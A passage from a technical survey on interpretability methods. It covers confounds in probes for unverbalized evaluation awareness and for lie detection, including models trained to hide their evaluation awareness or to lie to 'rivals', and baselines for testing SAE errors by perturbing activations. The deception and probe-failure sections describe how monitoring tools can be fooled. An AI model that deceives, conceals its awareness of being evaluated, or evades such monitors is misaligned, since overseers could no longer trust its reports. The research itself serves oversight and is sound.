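A prompt's source may not show whether a model believes it is being evaluated, which affects every study that labels prompts by source. Users sometimes test a model with jailbreaks in ordinary chats, and a model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to label prompts itself by adding the sign § to its answer when it believes it is being evaluated. They also trained it not to mention evaluation in its written reasoning.

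This model produced the sign on 99.7% of MMLU questions but on only 5.0% of HarmBench prompts. If a researcher labelled prompts by source, a perfect probe for the model's awareness would appear to fail on HarmBench. The sign was most common on benchmarks with structured answer formats, so format may be part of how the model recognises a test. Format cannot be the whole explanation, because the rate on MMLU fell to 0.1% when the system prompt included a statement that this was not an evaluation. A crossed design that treats format purely as a nuisance variable may therefore remove evidence that the model uses. Changing the stated context while keeping the question fixed avoids this problem.

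Donnelly and colleagues then tested how well ten linear probes predicted the sign. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. Another scored 0.931 on BBH but between 0.44 and 0.50 on the other three datasets. BBH prompts in this study begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

Matched training prompts remove some of these shortcuts. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a direction from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt stated that the model was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They tested the direction on user chats from WildChat and questions from MASK, an honesty benchmark. In all six models, the AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer but was below chance at several layers. Training on matched pairs keeps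 the direction from encoding the source of a prompt. The test still compares two sources, so a direction that overlaps with a difference in style between them could score well or badly for that reason.

### When two labels agree on every example

A stricter version of the problem arises with truth probes, which researchers hope to use as lie detectors. Some have found that a truth probe scores below chance on a model that has learned to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that the training labels alone can produce this result, so the low score is not enough to conclude that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

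In Jayabahu's game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit t, which is 0 or 1. Either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite, so the prescribed answer is

a = t for an ally

a = 1 − t for a rival

A researcher without labelled lies would train the truth probe on ally trials, where the model is honest. Training finds the weights w and constant b that minimise

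L(w, b) = Σ loss(w·hᵢ + b, tᵢ)

where hᵢ is the activation on trial i. On every ally trial tᵢ = aᵢ, so replacing one with the other does not change the sum or its minimum. A probe trained for truth and a probe trained for the prescribed answer are the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials the two labels are opposites. The AUROC for truth is the probability that a random trial with t = 1 scores higher than a random trial with t = 0, counting ties as half. For the prescribed answer, the trials with t = 0 are the positive cases, so its AUROC is the probability of the reverse. The two possibilities cover every pair of trials, which gives

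AUROC(truth) + AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1

For example, suppose two rival trials with t = 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with t = 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with t = 1 scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.4 against 0.3, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer. The two AUROCs sum to 1 whatever the activations contain, because the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth on rival trials. An AUROC for truth below chance on these trials is what one would expect if the probe followed the prescribed answer. It does not show that the activations lack information about the truth.

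Jayabahu tested this on Gemma-2-9B, after using reinforcement learning to train it to lie to rivals. The model gave false answers on every rival trial. Each prompt assigned two random letters to the values 0 and 1, to prevent the probe from relying on the output letter. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

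The score of 0.006 already shows that the activations carry information related to the truth, since reversing the sign of the probe gives 0.994. The mixed probe also has to give the right answer for allies. No linear combination of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role can do that, because t equals a for one role and 1 − a for the other. The activations must therefore contain some further trace of the bit.

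Jayabahu trained the mixed probe on 700 examples and the ally probe on about 350, and did not repeat the comparison with equal numbers, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from separating the labels. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may be detecting a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. The mixed probe then stayed at chance up to layer 16 of Gemma and rose to 1.000 in later layers. This makes copying less likely, although no model lied reliably in that version.

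Aliased labels do not always produce an inverted probe. Two other models trained on the game gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value. Probes trained on their ally trials, where the labels were also aliased, scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Aliased training labels therefore do not determine which property a probe will follow.

If the two sets of labels agree only partially, the problem is milder because some examples separate the two properties, but the probe may still rely on the wrong one. With weak regularisation, logistic regression on separable data approaches the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), this classifier tends to rely on simple features. Whitening the activations first gives all directions the same variance and removes the correlations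 between them. This can remove the tendency, and it made probes substantially more robust in experiments. Whitening cannot help with perfect aliasing, where the two sets of labels are identical, because it changes only the activations.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare conditions, such as different prompts or stages of the network's training, by training a new probe in each. If the scores differ, the activations may have changed, or the new training data may have produced a different probe. A frozen probe, trained once and applied to every condition, rules out the second explanation.

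Jayabahu compared the two approaches using 15 system prompts that told Llama-3.1-8B how to treat rivals, without changing the model's weights. One prompt supplied the frozen probe, and the other 14 served as tests. Probes refitted on each prompt's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, which suggests that some prompts invert the model's representation of truth. But the frozen probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, with no inversion.

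The largest gap was on a prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen probe 0.986. Both had classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy, so the usual validation would not have distinguished them. Differences in behaviour do not explain the spread in refitted scores, since two prompts under which the model lied to rivals about 80% of the time had scores of 0.998 and 0.080.

A frozen probe can also mislead, because it tests only whether one particular readout still works. When Jayabahu took a mixed probe from the version with the stated bit and applied it to a Gemma model that had to infer the bit, its AUROC fell to as low as 0.282. Refitted probes reached 1.000, so the information was present but the old direction no longer captured it. Since a refitted probe tests whether any readout of that type works, reporting both scores helps distinguish a loss of information from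 the failure of one readout.

### Stress tests of lie and deception probes

Many deception probes train on pairs of instructions, one telling the model to be honest and the other to deceive. The label is the instruction, which only partly agrees with whether the model lied. If both instructions are equally common, the rate of agreement is

½[(1 − d₁) + d₂]

where d₁ is the share of trials on which the model lies under the honest instruction and d₂ the share under the deceptive one. If these are 5% and 90%, the labels agree on 92.5% of trials, so a probe that reads only the instruction looks like a good lie detector. Jayabahu also inserted responses that gave no value for the bit and so could not be lies. The probes still separated the two instructions.

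In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two deception probes on statements that sound deceptive but mislead nobody. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one with paired instructions and the other with stories in which a character has a reason to lie. Both probes classified 87–100% of the statements as deceptive when they involved sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", or an actor reciting a character's lie. On paraphrases and translations of a lie, and on statements in the voice of a visiting alien, the false-positive rates were below 36%. With a medieval peasant persona, the false-positive rate was 96% for the probe trained on stories and 4% for the other.

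The low rates may partly reflect how the examples were built. The score is an average over all the tokens in a response, and the model's paraphrases and translations often include harmless remarks, such as an introduction to the paraphrase. The example printed for the alien persona says that Russia is the largest country, which is true, so it contains no falsehood for the probe to detect. The high rates are also hard to interpret because every example in these tests is labeled "honest", so the tests don't measure whether the probe would still rank real lies above recited ones. A framing that raised all scores equally would cause many false alarms at a fixed threshold without changing the ranking.

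von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, included both true and false answers under the same role-play prompt. They also used a different definition. Gupta and colleagues count a falsehood told in character as honest, whereas von Klinski and colleagues count it as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its default assistant self. They reason that users receive the same false content either way. A probe that flags a role-played falsehood is therefore wrong in one study and right in the other, and a researcher has to choose the definition before building the dataset.

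Their dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther. The system prompt therefore predicts the label perfectly. In a second version, the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt, so the prompt no longer predicts the label. This also reverses two other correlations, because the true answer is now the less likely one and disobeys the prompt.

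They also built three smaller tests in which truth always opposes one suspected confound:

- *Likelihood*: a scoring rule earlier in the chat rewards false answers, so the model expects another.
- *Persona belief*: the prompt says that a character privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but lets the reply agree or disagree.
- *Compliance*: the prompt demands square brackets, and the choice is between "(13)" and "[11]" as the answer to 7 + 6.

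On these tests, an AUROC near zero means the probe follows the confound. The table shows five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training data | Original prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
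| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced-opposite questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is a new probe that von Klinski and colleagues designed to remove the confounds. Its training data include forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt might say to always answer "No", and the user then asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. Both possible answers appear in the data, and the label depends only on which is factually correct. The correct answer to these questions disobeys the system prompt and is unlikely, whereas in ordinary training data the correct answer is usually obedient and likely. Mixing these questions with ordinary data therefore serves the same purpose as adding rival trials in Jayabahu's game.

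An ablation supports this explanation. With the same two topics as the probe in the first row, adding forced-opposite questions raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-prompt score from 0.885 to 0.975.

The perfect scores on the three small tests are unsurprising because the researchers chose the training data to break those correlations. The role-play results are better evidence. The new probe averaged at least 0.900 in both versions of the role-play test on all three models, which no other probe did. But on Gemma 3 27B with the shared prompt, the probe trained on replies to the same prompt scored higher, at 0.934 compared with 0.900 for the new probe. The new probe did worst on fictional worlds, and its score on a wizard from *Harry Potter* fell to 0.693 on that model.

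Some confounds remain unidentified. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three small tests but only 0.171 with the shared persona prompt. Something other than likelihood, persona belief or compliance must have caused the low score.

### Building a crossed dataset

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used crossing to build most of their 163,016 training transcripts for lie detection. They started with a conversation in which the assistant had answered honestly or deceptively, then added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply. They labeled each transcript by whether the final reply was a lie.

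| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | honest | lie |
| Deceptive | lie | honest |

If the four cells are equally common, neither the word "Yes" nor the honesty of the first answer by itself predicts the label, so the probe has to combine them. Hollinsworth and colleagues also controlled for length and number of messages. Where models had generated lies, the researchers added replies from other sources so that a probe could not use the model's own style as a shortcut.

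One test removes textual cues altogether by having two models deny the same hidden goal, which only one of them has. The best probe separated the two sets of activations with an AUROC of 0.995, although the transcripts have the same structure. In this test, the label coincides with which model produced the activations. The probe was not trained on these labels, so it could not have learned from them to identify the model instead, but a fully crossed design would also have each model deny having the other's goal.

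The studies above suggest the following procedure for a new dataset.

1. Define the property and list the other labels that could explain a good score. Gupta and colleagues recommend writing down two to five. For each, count the examples in all four combinations with the claimed property. An empty cell where the two should differ means that the probe cannot tell them apart.
2. Fill the empty cells from the same source as the others, for instance by rewriting each item in both formats. If a new source supplies a whole cell, source becomes another confound.
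3. Train a classifier on superficial features alone, such as length, first word and template. With the cells balanced, it should score near chance. Read a sample of any machine-written examples for accidental additions, such as answers.
4. Train the single-context probe and the mixed probe on the same number of examples, so that the amount of data does not explain the difference between them.
5. Keep at least one whole source out of training, with examples of both labels, and report the score for each cell separately. A pooled score can hide complete failure in a small cell.
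6. Where possible, check the labels against the model's own behaviour. For lie detection this means asking the question again without the pressure to lie, and for evaluation awareness it may require a specially trained model.

The most important cell is often the hardest to fill. A developer monitoring a model that has never been caught lying has no labelled lies from it, so they can't use the mixed training in Jayabahu's game. Forced-opposite questions are a partial substitute, since a researcher can write both answers without waiting for the model to lie. Testing whether a probe trained on these questions transfers to lies that the model chooses to tell requires separate data.

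## Choosing comparison directions when activations are perturbed

A probe can read a direction that the network doesn't use, even if the probe was trained on a crossed dataset. In a sensitivity test, a researcher checks whether the network uses the direction by moving an activation along it and measuring how much the output changes. Almost any large enough movement changes the output, so the researcher also has to move the activation the same distance in a comparison direction. In 2024, most of a worrying result about sparse autoencoders disappeared when researchers chose a better comparison direction.

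### The sensitivity curve

The test has four steps.

1. Run the network on a text and record the activation x at one layer and token position.
2. Choose a unit vector d and replace x with x + αd, starting with a small α.
3. Run the remaining layers and measure the KL divergence between the original next-token predictions and the new ones.
4. Repeat with larger values of α and many texts, and plot the average change against α.

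Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, ran this test on about 2 million tokens of web text. They perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small just before layer 6 and raised α from 0 to 101, which is more than the average distance of 81.6 between two real activations at that point. The curves typically start with a plateau, where the output hardly changes, and then rise roughly in a straight line. A direction is more sensitive if its curve rises sooner or higher.

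Two variants are common. Some researchers replace KL divergence with the distance between the original and perturbed activations at a late layer, which shows the plateau more clearly. Others rotate x towards d, which keeps the activation's length constant.

### Reconstruction errors that looked pathological

A sparse autoencoder's (SAE's) reconstruction of an activation x, written SAE(x), lies at some distance ε from x. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's residual-stream activations with their reconstructions and measured how much its predictions changed. For comparison, Gurnee also replaced each activation with x + εu, where u is a random unit vector, which is equally far from x. The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random replacements, depending on the layer, and Gurnee called the SAE errors pathological.

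Several simple explanations for the gap failed. Correcting the length of the reconstructions, which tend to be shorter than the originals, did not remove it. Errors compounding across many tokens did not explain it either, because the reconstruction still had more than twice the effect of a random vector when Gurnee replaced a single token's activation. The gap varied a lot between tokens. Some reconstructions were about as disruptive as the average random vector, and others were far more disruptive than any of the random vectors.

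If SAE errors do unusual damage for their length, training an SAE to shorten them may not make it much more faithful to the model. However, the same ratio would appear if SAE errors were ordinary and random vectors were unusually harmless.

### Matching the spread of real activations

A random unit vector gives every direction in the space equal weight, including directions along which real activations hardly vary. Later layers may respond little to those. Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024), in *Activation Plateaus & Sensitive Directions in GPT2*, therefore drew random points with the same mean μ and covariance Σ as real activations. (The covariance records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together.) Such a point is

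c = μ + Lz

where z is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and L is a matrix chosen so that LLᵀ = Σ.

Heimersheim and Mendel reported that real activations sit on plateaus. When they rotated a real activation towards a random point, GPT-2's predictions barely changed for about the first 40 degrees. When they started from a random point, the predictions changed immediately. They also reported sensitive directions, meaning that moving one real activation towards another changed the output sooner than moving it towards a covariance-matched random point.

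They propose error correction as the explanation for both results. If a network stores more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap, and each active feature adds a little noise to the others. A network that suppresses small amounts of noise would also suppress a change spread thinly over thousands of features, but it would respond sooner to a change of the same length concentrated on the few hundred features that differ between two real activations.

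### The subtraction hidden in "target minus x"

Moving an activation x towards a target t means perturbing it along t − x. Lee and Heimersheim pointed out that this direction contains −x, so the perturbation removes the original activation while it adds the target. An SAE latent's direction does not have to remove x, so comparing the two directions is unfair.

They proposed using the difference between two activations that are both unrelated to x, which they call a mixture. If an activation is a constant plus a sum of features, x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ, then

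x₁ − x₂ ≈ Σ [fᵢ(x₁) − fᵢ(x₂)]dᵢ

The constant cancels and leaves a combination of feature directions. Some features appear in negative amounts, which may have no meaning for the network.

A two-dimensional example shows how much the choice of direction matters. Suppose real activations take four values equally often: (4, 1), (4, −1), (−4, 1) and (−4, −1). Their mean is zero, and their standard deviations are 4 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The network's output depends only on whether the first coordinate is positive. Starting from x = (4, 1), a perturbation of length 5 changes the output if the first entry of its unit vector is below −0.8.

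In the table, z is a vector of standard normal numbers, c₁ and c₂ are covariance-matched random points, and r₁ and r₂ are two different real activations. For the real difference, r₁ also differs from x. The last column gives the share of all directions of each type that change the output.

| Direction | Formula before scaling | Example | Unit vector | Change output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | z | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | 20% |
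| Covariance-matched difference | c₁ − x | (−2, 1) − (4, 1) | (−1, 0) | 72% |
| Covariance-matched mixture | c₁ − c₂ | (−2, 1) − (1, −1) | (−0.83, 0.55) | 40% |
| Real difference | r₁ − x | (−4, −1) − (4, 1) | (−0.97, −0.24) | 67% |
| Real mixture | r₁ − r₂ | (−4, −1) − (4, −1) | (−1, 0) | 33% |

Isotropic directions do worst because, on average, half of their squared length lies along the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output. The differences do about twice as well as the mixtures, although nothing in this network responds specially to the targets. The differences do better because the targets average to zero, so target minus x averages to −x and mostly pushes the first coordinate down towards zero, while a mixture is equally likely to push it up or down. The covariance-matched and real versions differ because normally distributed points also fall between the four real values.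 For example, the point (−2, 1) matches no real activation.

The size of the hidden subtraction depends on the cosine between x and the target. If they have equal lengths and a cosine of k, a share (1 − k)/2 of the perturbation's squared length goes into removing x, which is one half when they are perpendicular. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports an average cosine of about 0.42 between real activations at an early layer, after subtracting the SAE's constant term. At that cosine, the share would be about 29%.

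Lee and Heimersheim found the same pattern in GPT-2 as in the example. Differences changed the output more than mixtures did, for both real and covariance-matched activations, and covariance-matched mixtures changed it more than isotropic directions did. The effect of subtraction also fits Jack Lindsey's earlier observation at Anthropic that switching off an active latent affects a model much more than doubling it.

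Real differences had a larger effect than covariance-matched differences, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found, but real mixtures and covariance-matched mixtures had almost the same effect. This casts doubt on the idea that real activations supply better feature directions, since the gap should then have appeared in the mixtures too. Subtracting x does not by itself explain the gap, because both kinds of difference subtract it.

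Heimersheim later added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the sensitive-direction results as of September 2024, because the baseline effects might largely explain them. Heimersheim did not withdraw the plateau results, which come from comparing starting points rather than directions. The same doubt about baseline effects applies to a comparison by Giglemiani and colleagues, which also used target minus x as the direction. In that comparison, the output changed most steeply after an average of 41.1 steps towards a real activation and 52.5 steps towards a covariance-matched one.

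### How much of the anomaly remained

Lee and Heimersheim repeated Gurnee's experiment with the new baselines. They confirmed that reconstructions change GPT-2's predictions much more than isotropic perturbations of the same length. But mixtures of that length generally had effects close to those of the reconstructions. At layer 6, mixtures and reconstructions had nearly the same average KL divergence for SAEs with a range of L0 values. The match was worse at some other layers, and the researchers could not explain why.

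*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024), a later paper on SAE errors, summarises this revision as finding that the effect disappears with the new baseline. That is fair for layer 6 but too strong for the model as a whole.

The mixture may also be slightly too lenient a baseline, because an SAE's error can itself remove part of x. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions by Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the originals. The linearly predictable part of the error, x − SAE(x), had a cosine of about 0.5 with x. Replacing x with SAE(x) therefore moves it partly along −x, which a mixture does not do on average. A closer comparison would remove as much of x as the SAE does and randomise only the rest of the error.

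### Latent directions and L0

Lee and Heimersheim also tested the directions of individual latents. For each text, they picked a latent that was inactive throughout that text but active in others, and added its direction to the activations. Every group of latents had a larger effect than isotropic directions, so all of them would have seemed unusually influential if that had been the only baseline. Compared with covariance-matched mixtures, the effect was sometimes larger and sometimes smaller, depending on the type of SAE and its L0.

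Latents from SAEs with a lower L0 had larger effects. This held for all three types of SAE in the study:

- *Local* SAEs learn to reconstruct the activation.
- *End-to-end* SAEs learn to preserve the model's final predictions.
- *End-to-end SAEs with a downstream term* learn to preserve the predictions and also the activations in later layers.

A large effect on the output is weak evidence that sparser SAEs find better features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which an L0 that was too low led latents to mix several correlated features. Such a latent could have a large effect on the output because it changes several features at once.

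The effect also differed among the three types of SAE, all with L0 near 30. End-to-end latents had the smallest effect. At short distances, local latents had a larger effect than those trained with the downstream term, though the gap narrowed as α grew. These results surprised Lee and Heimersheim because end-to-end training targets the model's predictions directly. They suggest that end-to-end latents may be spread more evenly over the space, which would make them behave more like isotropic directions.

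They also warn that comparing SAEs at equal L0 may not be fair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0. Matching on performance instead would give the end-to-end SAE a lower L0. Lower L0 is associated with larger effects, so the ranking could change.

The error curves also differ in shape among the three SAE types. For local SAEs, the curve stays close to the one for covariance-matched mixtures. For both end-to-end types, it stays low until a length of about 50 and then rises sharply. A test at a single length could therefore rank the same errors as unusually harmless or unusually harmful, depending on the length chosen.

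All these comparisons use the mean KL divergence over many tokens. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at individual curves, mixtures still generally had more effect than isotropic directions, but the pattern was less clear.

### What later work found about SAE errors

An SAE error can have an ordinary effect for its length and still be far from random. Engels and colleagues used linear regression to predict SAE errors from the original activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. Depending on the SAE, the regressions explained 70–95% of the variance in the squared length of the error and 15–72% of the variance in the error vector itself, whereas pure noise would be unpredictable. The SAEs consistently reconstructed certain parts of the activation space and certain tokens poorly, and larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

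They then split each error into the part the regression predicted and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error, and restored one part at a time. Restoring either part recovered the model's performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. This agrees with the revised view of Gurnee's result, since neither part did unusual damage for its length. The nonlinear part was harder to reduce, staying nearly constant in the middle layers as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0.

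Specialised training data may shift this balance. In *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025), SAEs trained only on clinical text had smaller errors than general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear.

Two papers from 2026 show that an error's length does not determine its effect on the output. One of them, *ReSAE*, removes the linearly predictable part of each activation before training the SAE. The resulting SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones but preserved the model's predictions better when they replaced activations at several layers at once.

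*ScopeSAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose reconstructions gave better predictions than the original activations. The prediction gradient is the direction in which a small change affects the loss fastest, so a small perturbation perpendicular to it should hardly matter. But adding the full perpendicular component of the error back to the reconstruction raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.33. The local gradient was thus a poor guide to the effect of an error of realistic size, which is a good reason to measure the whole curve of loss against perturbation size.

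### Where covariance matching falls short

Matching the covariance works poorly if a single direction dominates it. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that the first principal component, the direction along which activations vary most, accounts for 97% of the variance in the middle of GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This happens because some models produce a few extremely large values, often at the first token of a text.

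Before scaling, a mixture drawn from GPT-2's full covariance would have, on average, 97% of its squared length along the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan found that the SAEs reconstruct this direction almost perfectly, so it contributes less than 0.3% of the total SAE error. The SAE error and the comparison perturbation could therefore have the same length but lie in almost entirely different parts of the space.

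A direction can have high variance and still have little effect. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a case from Braun and colleagues in which the highest-variance direction at one site had no functional effect after the first token. A comparison direction that points mostly along such an axis will also have little effect, which will make the model look sensitive to any direction compared with it. The problem was probably small in Lee and Heimersheim's study, because real mixtures, which would mostly come from ordinary tokens, had nearly the same effect as covariance-matched ones. In other models, leaving out the first token can help. It lowers the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

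Random points can be told apart from real activations even when their mean and covariance match. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) passed both kinds through a few layers and measured how their lengths changed. Real activations generally grew moderately, while the random points often shrank. At the best layer, the change in length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen 3 8B, 0.983 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.997 for OLMo 3 7B. Comparison directions built from real activations avoid this mismatch, at least in the activations used to build them.

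### A stricter test with real differences

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, return to the question of whether feature directions are special, with both problems in mind. They rotate the activation by an angle α:

x(α) = cos(α)x + sin(α)‖x‖d⊥

Here d⊥ is the direction d with its component along x removed, scaled to length 1. The rotation still multiplies x by cos(α), but this factor is the same for every direction, so no direction has a larger effect just because it subtracts more of x. They measure the response at the second-to-last layer because *Activation Plateaus* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) found that plateaus become clearer with more layers between the perturbation and the measurement.

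Their candidate features include contrastive directions, which average the differences between at least 30 pairs of prompts that differ in one concept, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The strictest baseline averages 30 differences between randomly paired activations. It has the same construction and a similar covariance but no shared concept. (*SteerCheck* (2026) stays closer still to the original with random sign flips, as in the study of search models.)

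Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also changed what they compare. Earlier tests asked whether a feature direction has more effect than some baseline direction, and the answer depended on how sensitive that baseline happened to be. The new test takes two directions of the same type and asks whether each has more effect than a blend of the two. It summarises the answer in an exponent p, estimated from the angles at which the response crosses a threshold. If both directions are equally sensitive, an even blend crosses the threshold when the sine of its angle is

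2^(1/2 − 1/p)

times the sine for either direction alone. At p = 2 this factor is 1, so the blend works as well as the pure directions. Above 2, the blend needs a larger rotation.

| Directions in Gemma-2-9B | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active SAE latents | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Optimised for a large response | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
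| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Isotropic | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The contrastive directions and SAE latents have clearly higher p than the baselines, but the effect is small. An even blend needs a sine about 6% larger at p = 2.42 and about 4% larger at p = 2.28. The effect may be small partly because the directions are imperfect. In a toy network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and fell towards 2 as they rotated away from them.

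The result for contrastive directions held in five other models. The result for SAE latents comes from 33 latents of a single SAE at an early layer, so it is stronger evidence about those latents than about SAEs in general. A high exponent p does not by itself show that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments, a search for directions with the highest p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

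## Matching sparsity and cosine similarity in synthetic activations

The tests so far perturb an activation along a single direction or a blend of two. A real activation contains many active latents, and which ones occur together may matter. Giglemiani and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by building synthetic activations from SAE latents and comparing their effects with those of real activations. If an activation is only a "bag of SAE latents", an unstructured sum, any typical set of latents should behave like the set found in a real text.

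They concluded that it does not, and that both the sparsity of the latents and the angles between them matter. The first conclusion is well supported. The evidence about sparsity and angles is much weaker, because the synthetic activations also differed in their distance from the perturbation's starting point.

### Firing frequency and L0

In this study, a latent's sparsity means its firing frequency, not the SAE's L0. Joseph Bloom trained the SAE and described it in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024). The SAE has about 25,000 latents and an L0 of 14.68 at the layer used here, so the average firing frequency is about 0.06%.

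The latents' firing frequencies add up to L0, but they don't determine which latents fire together. Two latents that each fire on 10% of inputs add 0.2 to L0 whether they fire independently, and so coincide on 1% of inputs, or always fire together. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations in which a researcher can set these properties separately. Its standard dataset has 16,384 features with base firing probabilities from 0.05% to 40%, and an L0 of 34. Some features can fire only when a parent feature does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". Others, such as "dog" and "bird", exclude each other.

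Giglemiani and colleagues gave each synthetic activation the same number of active latents (L0) as the real activation it was modelled on. Their comparison therefore varies firing frequency and does not test whether L0 matters.

### Three ways to build a synthetic activation

Each method encodes a real activation x with the SAE to get the active latents and their values. It then replaces those latents with others, keeps the values, and decodes the result.

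- *Random latents*: choose the replacements at random.
- *Frequency-matched*: replace each latent with one drawn from the ten latents closest to it in firing frequency.
- *Cosine-matched*: choose a new strongest latent first, then choose the others by their angle to it.

The cosine-matched method first replaces the strongest latent in x. From the 100 live latents with the most similar firing frequencies, it selects the one whose cosine with the original is closest to 0.42, the average cosine between two real activations. It then replaces every other latent in x with one that has the same cosine with the new strongest latent as the original had with the old one. For example, a latent that had a cosine of 0.3 with the old strongest latent is replaced by one that has a cosine of 0.3 with the new strongest latent.

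The strongest latent is a sensible anchor because it supplies about 49% of the total latent activation on average, compared with about 10% for the next strongest. But the method matches firing frequency only for this latent, and it controls few of the angles between latents. Real activations that the SAE reconstructed well had about 21 active latents, which form 210 pairs, and only 20 of those include the strongest latent. Two latents that each have a cosine of 0.18 with the strongest, the average in real activations, can have any cosine between −0.94 and 1 with each other. Giglemiani and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic activations do not closely match the real distribution of cosines.

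The cosine of 0.42 is between a latent in the synthetic activation and a latent in x, where the perturbation starts, whereas the other cosines are between latents within the synthetic activation. The "bag of latents" hypothesis is about these internal relations.

### The step of steepest change

The researchers ran GPT-2 on ten-token prompts and perturbed the last token's activation after the first of the model's 12 layers. They moved it from x towards a target t in 100 steps of length 0.5:

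x(n) = x + 0.5n · (t − x)/‖t − x‖

At each step they measured how far the activation after the last layer had moved from its original value. This distance typically rises slowly, jumps, and then levels off. They recorded the step at which it rose most steeply for 1,000 perturbations towards each type of target. The targets included the synthetic activations, other real activations, and covariance-matched random points.

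To compare two sets of 1,000 steps, they used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. Let F(s) be the share of perturbations whose steepest change came at or before step s. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares at any step:

KS = maxₛ |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

If 70% of the perturbations towards real activations and 25% of those towards random points have had their steepest change by step 45, the gap at that step is 0.45. The statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. For two independent samples of 1,000 from the same distribution, it exceeds about 0.06 only 5% of the time.

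| Target | Mean step | Standard deviation | KS distance from real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activations | 41.11 | 10.40 | 0 |
| Random points | 52.49 | 10.21 | 0.45 |
| Frequency-matched | 49.61 | 13.25 | 0.28 |
| Cosine-matched | 43.48 | 12.79 | 0.11 |

By these figures, each additional kind of matching makes the synthetic activations more realistic. Giglemiani and colleagues infer that the relationships between latents matter.

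### Distance from the starting point

The steps in this test have a fixed length, so they cover a larger fraction of the distance to a nearby target than to a distant one. After moving a distance of 20, an activation is halfway to a target 40 away but only 43% of the way to a target 46 away. A nearer target can therefore cause an earlier jump even if nothing else about it is special.

In an appendix, the researchers repeated the test with steps scaled to the distance:

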